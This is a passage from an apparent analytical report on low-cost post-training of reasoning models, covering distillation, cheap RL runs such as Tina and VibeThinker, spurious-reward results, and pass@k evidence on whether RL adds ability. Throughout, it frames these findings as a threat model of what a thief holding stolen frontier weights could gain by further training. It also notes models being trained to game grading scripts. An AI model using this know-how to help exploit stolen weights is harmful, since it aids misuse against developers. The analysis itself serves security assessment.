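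Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried both substitutes in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 256 competition problems. A non-reasoning mathematics model more than twice its size scored 11.7% on the same problems. Fine-tuning on fifty solutions from QwQ raised the smaller model's score to 19.3%, and fifty QwQ solutions with wrong final answers did just as well, at 21.2%.

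For the first substitute, the assistant version of the same Qwen model attempted 50 problems 1,024 times each, and the researchers kept only correct solutions of reasonable length. Training on nearly 5,000 of these gave 11.5%. Filtering the solutions could not add a way of working that the assistant didn't already have.

The experts did worse. Former competition mathematicians wrote detailed solutions to the 50 problems and revised them three times, but no version took the model above 5.5%. Du and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the solutions mixed personal styles. They also noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, which hides how they got there. Fifty solutions are too few to rule experts out, and the researchers expect that better human examples could work. On this evidence, though, a thief might get more from paying experts to set problems and check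 answers than to write solutions.

The lack of a teacher matters less to a thief who wants a small model that is cheap to run, because a stolen frontier model would be an excellent teacher. Whoever holds its weights can also read its full reasoning, which a company selling access may hide.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

The failure of filtered attempts in Du and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter for a frontier model, because such a model already reasons at length. Its attempts have the right form and vary in quality, which gives a filter something to work with. Suppose the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

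1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

When a verifier picks out a model's successful attempt at a problem, that attempt becomes a better training example than the model's typical one. The method produces no examples from problems the model never solves.

There is good evidence that models can improve this way. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a code-writing model generated programs and trained only on those that passed a strict test of whether they ran. The gains built up over several rounds, and on all 25 held-out tasks the model beat one trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), self-improvement is most powerful where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code.

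*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents a harder case for the missing-teacher argument, because it used no verifier. The researchers had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions, right or wrong. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a test made of programming-contest problems. The researchers excluded unlikely tokens when sampling the solutions, and they argue that training on them taught the model to avoid stray errors where only one token is right, while keeping multiple tokens likely where several approaches could work.

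The original Qwen model solved 53.5% of the problems at least once in five attempts, a measure called pass@5. After training, it solved slightly more than that in a single attempt. So a large part of the gain may be greater reliability on problems the model could already solve some of the time, although its pass@5 also rose, to 71.6%.

Models that already reasoned at length gained much less, between 2.1 and 5.3 points. The strongest Qwen model in the study, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, rose from 66.1% to 68.2%, closing only about a fifth of the gap to its original pass@5 of 76.7%. Zhang and colleagues trained the reasoning models for 300 steps and the others for 2,500, so longer training might have improved the reasoning models more. Still, a stolen frontier model would resemble the reasoning models, which gained little from this method.

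The lack of a teacher is therefore an obstacle to copying s1, but not a general limit on improvement. Frontier developers also lack teachers, so they train their own. According to the Interconnects review of post-training recipes, DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions, then used its output to help start R1's training. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, was trained on the traces of three specialist models that had each gone through reinforcement learning, and then went through reinforcement learning itself. A thief could do the same, but would have to supply the tasks and verifiers.

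## Tina and VibeThinker: reinforcement learning on small budgets

Tasks and verifiers are easiest to find in competition mathematics, where past contests provide thousands of problems with published answers. Small teams have used these problems to test how little reinforcement learning can cost. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) improved a small reasoning model for $9. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B. The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo spent $7,800 on this model, which matched DeepSeek R1 on mathematics contests. Both models have about 1.5 billion parameters.

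### Tina's nine-dollar run

Tina started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, although Wang and colleagues call it a base model. It already reasoned at length and solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (23.3%) with one attempt at each.

The team rented two L40S chips at about $1 an hour each and used the same chips to generate the model's attempts and to train it on those attempts. At every step the model made four attempts at each of eight problems, with a limit of 3,584 tokens per attempt. The reward was mostly for a correct answer and partly for the right format. The team trained only LoRA matrices of rank 32, and a step usually took less than a minute.

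The best model was trained on 7,000 problems from an earlier public project, Open-RS. After 450 steps, about half of one pass through the problems, it solved 13 of 30 AIME problems (43.3%). Training to that point cost about $8 and testing cost $1. All the paper's experiments cost $798 in total.

To compare LoRA with full training, Wang and colleagues used the data and scoring rules from projects that had trained every weight of the same starting model. They then retested those projects' models. The scores below are averages over six math and science tests.

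| Source of the data and scoring rules | Cost of full training | Score | Cost of LoRA run | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | $2,268 | 44.9 | $59 | 48.2 |
| DeepScaleR | $3,629 | 48.7 | $84 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS2 | $42 | 41.6 | $15 | 50.6 |

The Tina paper claims a 260-fold cost saving, which seems to be DeepScaleR's $3,629 divided by the full cost of Tina's best run, about $14. Open-RS2 is the fairer comparison because it used the same problems, and Tina's saving over it is only about threefold.

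The 43.3% also reflects a lot of luck. The team saved 17 checkpoints during this run, tested each once and reported the best. Fifty steps earlier the model scored 26.7% on AIME, and fifty steps later it scored 20.0%. Swings like these are mostly noise, since two test runs on such a benchmark can differ by as much as fifteen points, according to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026). The average AIME score over all 17 checkpoints is 32.5%. The starting model averaged 29.0% when the team tested it ten times, so the typical gain was three or four points.

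The model trained on DeepScaleR's data, which the team also tested ten times, provides better evidence. Its best checkpoint scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, the same as the fully trained DeepScaleR in the same tests. It reached that score a fifth of the way through its run, after about $17 of training. On a wider set of seven tests, its average rose from 45.8% to 48.3%. With more training, its AIME score fell to 18.7% by step 2,500, well below its score before training.

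Wang and colleagues think that LoRA works so quickly because RL mainly adjusts the form of the reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. One of their experiments supports this more strongly than they claim. They removed the reward for correct answers and kept only rewards for features such as tidy structure and lack of repetition. The best checkpoint averaged 50.6%, compared with 49.5% for the version that also rewarded correct answers, but took 850 steps instead of 500. If a model can improve this much without any signal about which answers are right, the training probably taught it little mathematics.

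### How Weibo trained VibeThinker

Weibo began with a much weaker reasoner, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained mostly on mathematics. It scored 6.7% on AIME 2024. The team first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it many ways of solving problems, then RL to make the successful ones more likely.

This plan changed how the team chose a checkpoint after fine-tuning. Trainers usually keep the one that gets the most problems right in a single attempt. Weibo used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first is better on a single attempt, 50% to 40%. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves

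1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98%

The second checkpoint is a far better starting point for RL. The first checkpoint's attempts at any given problem either all succeed or all fail, so they lack the differences in reward that GRPO uses to train the model.

The team divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics and had a language model write test problems for each. It saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and picked the one with the highest pass@k in each subject. It then averaged the weights of these four checkpoints to make one model. Xu and colleagues report that the merged model also did well on single attempts, so the variety did not reduce accuracy.

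In the RL stage, the team gave more weight to problems near the limit of the model's ability, those it solved about half the time. If p is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the training code multiplies the GRPO advantages by

w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

D measures how far p is from one half, and λ sets how sharply the weight falls as D grows. With four successes in eight attempts, D is 0 and the weight is 1. With two successes D is 0.13, and with one it is 0.32. If λ is 4, a value chosen here for illustration, the weights are 0.59 and 0.28. A problem with seven successes gets the same weight as a problem with one. As the model improves, problems that were too hard gain weight because their p moves towards one half, while problems it has mastered lose weight.

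Weibo used RL to train the model on mathematics first, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and then 32,000, and on programming afterwards. Fine-tuning and RL together took 3,900 H800 GPU-hours, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek R1's post-training cost $294,000 on the same basis. The $7,800 excludes pretraining and producing the example solutions, most of which came from public datasets.

The larger VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a longer process that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming:

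- In the first of two supervised stages, the model went five times through a broad set of examples in mathematics, programming, science and general chat. Unnamed "strong teacher models" had written several solutions to each reasoning problem.
- The second stage was two passes over a hard subset. The team dropped solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens and problems that VibeThinker-1.5B solved more than about a quarter of the time.
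- RL followed in mathematics, then programming, then science. Late in the mathematics stage, the team began to pay slightly more for short correct answers than for long ones.
- The team collected correct solutions from the checkpoints saved after each RL stage and fine-tuned a single model on them, favouring solutions which that model still found unlikely. A last round of RL trained it to follow instructions.

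Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Weibo published neither the GPU-hours nor tests of what each stage contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much compute the training took or how much of the gain came from RL rather than the teachers.

### Where the small models keep up

VibeThinker-1.5B beat the original DeepSeek R1, a model more than 400 times its size, on three mathematics contests, but not on programming or science tests. One of the contests, HMMT, is run by students at Harvard and MIT. All scores are percentages.

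| Test | Before training | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 0.0 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 16.4 | 46.7 | 71.5 |

The scores from before training make the improvement look larger than it was. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25%, and a model that scores 16.4% must often be failing to give a usable answer. Part of the gain is the usual effect of training a base model to answer questions.

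The 3B model did better in every field, and Weibo compared it with much newer models:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

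On AIME, the 3B model matches models hundreds of times its size, but so many models now score above 90% that the contest barely distinguishes between them. The 3B model falls behind the larger ones as the tests get harder. An outside report, *Limite 1B* (2026), lists VibeThinker-3B's scores on seven mathematics tests that range from school contests to problems from recent research papers. The two highest scores, 94% and 92%, are close to the AIME scores Weibo reported, and the lowest is 30%.

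Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the programming results. Weibo also entered the model in eight LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, shortly before its release. The model passed all the hidden tests on 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 116 for Kimi K2.5 and 128 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. But these were short, self-contained puzzles. According to the model card, as cited by Raschka, Weibo did not train the model to use tools or to work as a programming agent, so it could not replace a frontier model on a real software project.

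Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that reasoning fits into a small number of weights, while broad knowledge needs many. The GPQA results loosely fit this explanation, but size cannot be the only reason. In Weibo's own comparison, Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scored 76.2% on GPQA, six points higher. Weibo had started from an older model that specialised in code, and practice on checkable problems would not supply facts missing from that model's pretraining.

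A few thousand dollars of training, with a stolen frontier model as the teacher, might therefore produce a capable model specialized in mathematics or programming that runs on a single chip. VibeThinker is much weaker evidence that such training would improve the frontier model itself, which already reasons at length.

### What fails on seven dollars

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models on an even smaller budget. Each run had one A40 chip for 24 hours, which cost about $7.20 and allowed roughly 300 steps of GRPO with LoRA. The runs used the same training problems and 3,584-token limit as Tina's best model. AMC is an easier contest that students take before AIME.

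| Model | Earlier training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Distillation, then long RL | 28.9 → 40.0 | 58.8 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | General assistant | 2.5 → 2.5 | 24.2 → 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | General assistant | 1.0 → 1.0 | 10.6 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics specialist | 3.8 → 4.8 | 22.2 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning model | 9.4 → 8.5 | 46.9 → 48.3 |

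Only DeepScaleR clearly improved, and even that gain is doubtful. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who made DeepScaleR, had measured it at 43.1% on AIME 2024 before this extra training. The $7 run therefore ended below the score its starting model had already achieved in their tests. They had trained DeepScaleR with up to 24,000 tokens per attempt, so it may only have learned to reason in far fewer tokens. Khan and colleagues also suggest that it became more concise.

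The general assistants got better at the easier MATH500 problems during training but did not improve on the contest problems, perhaps partly because they almost never solve problems this hard. If a model solves a problem 2.5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 82% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. There may also have been a mistake in the final testing, because the contest scores were exactly the same as before training, and even an untouched model usually scores a little differently on a second test.

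The last two models could get worse. With large LoRA matrices of rank 256, Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH500 fell sharply during training, and Qwen3-0.6B followed a similar pattern. At lower ranks, both models' scores changed little. Khan and colleagues argue that a short, noisy run disrupts a model that its developer has already tuned closely to the task. If they are right, a thief who trains a heavily post-trained model this way could make it worse. But the evidence is weak, because they ran each setting once and used the same learning rate for every model. A lower rate might have prevented the drop.

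Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Weibo had a thousand times the budget and trained the model to imitate worked solutions before starting RL.

### Why bigger models and longer attempts cost more

In RL, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model has to write its own training text, and most of it is useful only once. The run that produced the best Tina model generated at most

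450 steps × 32 attempts × 3,584 tokens ≈ 52 million tokens

Tina's token total is very small for RL. According to the model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the first stage of DeepScaleR's training alone ran for 1,040 steps of 1,024 attempts each. If every attempt had used the full limit of about 8,000 tokens, that stage would have generated more than 8 billion tokens, over 160 times Tina's total.

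Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, and training on it takes about three times as many. A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore needs about 20 times as much arithmetic per token as Tina. Raising Tina's limit of 3,584 tokens to the 65,536 that Weibo used for VibeThinker-3B allows 18 times as many tokens. If cost rose in proportion, these two changes would raise Tina's $8 training cost to about $2,900. Making 1,024 attempts per step, as DeepScaleR did, instead of 32 would raise the cost to about $94,000.

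Actual costs can be lower or higher than estimated. Small models often leave part of a chip idle, so a somewhat larger one may cost less than its size suggests. In *PEFT-Arena* (2026), supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, including the tests, took about 60 GPU-hours for 3-billion-parameter models and 100 for 7-billion-parameter ones. Long attempts raise costs because the software has to refer back to every earlier token to produce the next one, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest. A very large model also has to be spread over many chips, which spend time exchanging data.

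Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek R1's training, with about 8,000 steps and a context length of at least 32,000 tokens, would take 70,000 GPU-hours even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They instead started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000 as the model improved, which reduced the whole run to 3,800 GPU-hours.

Weibo used the same approach for VibeThinker-1.5B, but it failed on the 3B model. Cutting attempts short early in training weakened the model's long reasoning, and raising the limit later did not fully restore it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the 3B model began RL with better reasoning habits, so a tight limit cut off useful reasoning instead of the rambling it had cut off in the smaller model. They allowed the full 64,000 tokens from the first step. A stolen frontier model would start with even better habits, so its holder would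 probably have to do the same.

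## Tests of whether cheap reasoning gains carry over

Most of the cheap gains described so far are higher scores on a few mathematics contests by models derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A thief would want a model that does better on problems it has never seen, preferably including problems outside mathematics. Many of the published gains were smaller in careful retests. Experiments suggest that short runs of reinforcement learning (RL) mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do.

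### Retests of small reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens that the software happens to pick. This alone could move a model's score by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different hardware moved it by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, and they retested published models that way:

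| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 (1.5B) | RL | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | RL | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | RL | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | RL | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| s1.1 (7B) | Imitation of DeepSeek R1 | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Imitation of DeepSeek R1 | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

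Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024 could easily be chance. Its scores had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten runs, and its starting model's had one of 4.8, so the standard error of the difference is

√((7.7² + 4.8²) / 10) ≈ 2.9 points

which is more than the gain of 2.6. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points, over three times its standard error, and it was the only RL-trained descendant of DeepSeek's small distilled model to improve clearly across the board. It was also one of the most expensive.

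Oat-Zero gained seven points on the 2024 contest but did not improve on the 2025 one. The two models that imitated R1 improved on both. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gives more reliable gains than the RL recipes of early 2025. A thief with a frontier model can't use this method because they have no stronger model to imitate.

Some published gains were inflated by low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers with Alibaba's official figures and with the retests, which Prabhu had also worked on. Most of the papers reported too low a score for the untrained model, for example because they used the wrong prompt format or cut answers short. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than a correctly tested untrained one. Training a model to put its answer where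 the grading script reads it will raise the score, but a better prompt would do the same without training.

### Random rewards and memorised tests

In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewards unrelated to whether the answers were correct. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 300 steps of GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and varied only the rule for scoring attempts. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

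| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The low starting score explains part of this. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3% before further training. From that starting point, correct rewards added about 14 points and coin-toss rewards about 6, although this comparison combines results from two test set-ups.

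Random rewards can still change the weights, by strengthening whatever the model is already confident about. This happens because GRPO usually stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value. Within those limits, the pushes from random rewards cancel out on average. Below the lower limit, the average push is upwards, and above the upper limit it is downwards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through two cases. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes balance.

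Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math, which often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. But if those rates had stayed the same, switching every answer to code would have raised the score to only 60.9%, a gain about half as large as the one from the coin toss.

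Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to memorisation. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It did the same for 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, but for none from AIME 2025 or from a newer test called LiveMathBench. The older problems, and probably their solutions, had been in its pretraining data, which researchers call contamination.

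Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. They gave partial credit based on how close the model's answer was, because it almost never got every decimal right. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave little or nothing, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data. The correct reward had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On OLMo2-7B, whose pretraining was less focused on mathematics, only correct rewards gave significant gains.

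Later work has not fully settled the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular network layers and argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training with random rewards on problems thought to be absent from Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and concludes that this training mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are.

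These findings weaken some of the earlier evidence. Tina, s1, LIMO and VibeThinker-1.5B are all built on Qwen2.5 models, so their gains on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 may come partly from recall. Scores on AIME 2025, where VibeThinker-1.5B also did well, are more trustworthy.

A thief who only watched familiar benchmarks might also believe for weeks that a broken verifier was working. Shao and colleagues also report that models that had already been through RL barely improved with nearly any reward, including the correct one, which matters for a stolen frontier model. Their runs were short and the problems were fairly easy by frontier standards, but cheap gains are clearly harder to find in a finished model.

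### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics problems are easy to collect, so a thief would benefit if training a model on them also improved its other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that many that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. The training method was a better predictor of whether gains carried over than the model's size or family. RL-trained models usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by imitation often lost some.

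To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The other generated its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers, using GRPO.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
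| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |

The programming result is the most useful one for a thief. RL on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. Imitation also badly damaged the ability to follow instructions, which RL left intact.

The jump in planning scores from 10.7% to over 65% probably means that the base model had been failing to give usable answers, since mathematics problems can hardly have taught either copy to plan. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain in other fields by its relative gain in mathematics. The individual scores are a better guide than this index, because ACPBench, the planning test, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the RL model's gain across the four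 reasoning tests outside mathematics.

Huan and colleagues found that RL transfers better to other subjects, while Hochlehnert and colleagues thought imitation generalised better to new mathematics problems. These findings can both be right, because imitating a strong reasoner may teach more mathematics while disturbing more of what the model already knew. The RL copy's internal activations and token probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's than the imitation copy's did.

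The experiment started from a base model, which had a lot to gain from learning to reason at length and finish with a clear answer. A stolen assistant would already do both, so the safer conclusion for its holder is that RL on mathematics need not harm other skills. A large gain in medicine or planning would probably require training on tasks from those fields.

### Whether RL adds ability

To find out whether RL gives a model a new ability, researchers have to know what the model could do before. A single attempt per problem is a poor guide, because a model may know a method and rarely choose it. They therefore use pass@k, as Weibo did when it chose checkpoints for VibeThinker. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, then over 100 attempts

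pass@100 = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So the model has an 87% chance of solving, at least once, a problem it appears unable to solve. If training raises its success rate to 50%, its score on single attempts will rise sharply, but the model could already sometimes solve the problem before that training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to argue that RL mostly selects among existing abilities. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), their RL-trained models easily beat the base models on single attempts, but the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this pattern in detail in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

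| Attempts allowed | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| After RL | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

One attempt by the RL-trained model did about as well as four by the base model, and 64 attempts did about as well as 128. At 256 attempts, RL gave no advantage.

Large values of k can exaggerate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked a sample of the base models' successful solutions for sound reasoning.

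The main evidence on the other side comes from much longer training. According to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL solved tasks that the base model failed even with many attempts. Other experiments also found more than selection:

- In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Llama 3.1 did not manage this.
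- Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned individual functions such as f and g. RL then taught them to compute f(g(x)), a combination withheld from the earlier training.
- Qu also reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) improved scores at high k by applying RL directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints. When they fine-tuned on examples first, RL mostly sharpened the model's existing choices.
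- The coding company Cursor found that average and best-of-k scores rose together when it retrained Kimi K2.5.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. RL can extend what a model does, given enough training and tasks that combine skills it already has. But the cheap runs in this field are short, and most of their measured gain seems to come from selecting among answers the model could already give. Bansal and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution about training a finished model further, since its developer has already fine-tuned it on examples.

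### The few tokens that RL changes

If RL mainly selects, it should leave most of a model's token choices unchanged. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four RL-trained models with their starting models, token by token, on the same text. The trained model's top-ranked token differed from the starting model's at only 1% to 4% of positions. In at least 97% of those cases, the trained model's top token was already among the starting model's top five, and on average it ranked about second.

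The changes came mostly where the starting model's next-token predictions were uncertain. Akgül and colleagues measured this uncertainty with entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% probability, and 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at the changed positions as elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much these few choices matter. They had the base model generate the text, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL model's. These replacements made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain. So few tokens can have such a large effect because each one influences all the text that follows.

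Some of the gain was superficial. The RL model opened its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. Most of the later changes were ordinary rewordings, and the useful ones were hard to imitate. The s1 team had improved a trained reasoner by adding "Wait", but using a fixed rule to insert it into this base model's answers cut the score to 4.5%. The RL model had apparently learned when to stop and check, and a fixed rule cannot reproduce that timing.

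The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the RL model's 61.4%. Its 5.9-point lead over the base model was within the margin of error. So the RL model's choices may help with problems that neither model solves alone, but the experiment could not establish this.

Akgül and colleagues used their findings to build a cheaper method, ReasonMaxxer. It works in four steps:

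- The starting model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems.
- The trainer keeps 50 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, which gives 1,000 attempts.
- In those attempts, the software marks the few percent of tokens where the model was least certain.
- A LoRA run makes the marked tokens more likely if they came from correct attempts and less likely if they came from wrong ones. It holds the model's other choices close to the original.

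The whole process costs between $4 and $25 because the model never has to generate new attempts during training. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. A version trained with RL, at an estimated cost of $6,300, averaged 48.5%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving out the wrong attempts halved the gain on MATH-500, so they contributed about as much to the gain as the correct ones.

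These figures have the weakness that Chandak and colleagues criticised in other papers, a baseline score well below what others have measured. Akgül and colleagues report that ReasonMaxxer raised DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from 43.6% to 66.2% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model at 84.9% without it. A tight limit on answer length may explain the difference, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found this model very sensitive to such limits. In that case, the method may have taught the model to finish sooner without improving its mathematics much. The token comparisons don't depend on these scores, but the claim that a few dollars can replace a full RL run does.

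### Forecasting the gain from the starting model

If RL makes existing solutions more likely, a trainer should be able to estimate its effect in advance by sampling the untrained model. Sun and colleagues tested this on published pairs of models before and after RL on mathematics. They found that the number of attempts the base model needs to match the trained one roughly follows

N(base) ≈ α × N(RL)^β

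where α and β depend on the model and the test. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this form well up to 64 attempts if α is 4 and β is 0.83. Sixteen attempts by the trained model are then worth 4 × 16^0.83, or about 40, by the base model.

Sun and colleagues predicted the trained models' scores with an average error of about 3 to 5 points, including for models added after they had fitted the rule. The error was 4.2 points when they had no trained version of the target model to learn from. The rule also worked on GPQA's science questions and on tests of instruction following, so selection seemed to explain much of the change outside mathematics too. But they allowed at most 16 attempts and mostly studied one training recipe, and they warn against using the rule as a general forecast of RL.

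A rule like this needs solutions to select from. Qu distinguishes how often a model produces a complete solution from whether it can carry out each step when asked for that step alone, both of which a trainer can measure beforehand. RL can make complete solutions common if they sometimes turn up, but ordinary RL may get stuck if the model can do every step and never puts them together. Qu trained three small models on artificial tasks that required combining steps. Models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve when they never sampled a complete solution. After they were trained on a modest number of worked examples of the combination, RL produced large gains.

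Even a good set of problems teaches a model less as the model masters it. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate puzzles and kept adjusting the difficulty towards puzzles the model could solve only some of the time. Their models kept improving after training on fixed sets had levelled off, with a final score on one task of 71.8, compared with 33.3. So when a cheap training run stops improving a model, the model may still be able to improve with problems better matched to its ability.

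This makes a stronger starting model more valuable to train. A model that solves a hard task on 2% of attempts succeeds at least once in about 15% of groups of eight attempts. A stronger model that solves it on 20% of attempts succeeds at least once in about 83% of groups, so it can learn from more than five times as many.

The developer's own RL will have used up some of that potential before a theft. The holder of a copy can check how much is left by comparing its scores on one attempt and on many, using new tasks in the field of interest. A wide gap means RL has room to raise the single-attempt score. It also means anyone with a reliable verifier can get many of the same solutions without training, by sampling repeatedly and keeping an attempt that passes. RL would then mainly reduce the number of attempts needed, and could also help on similar tasks for which the holder has no verifier.

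## Composer 2: a coding company retrains Kimi K2.5

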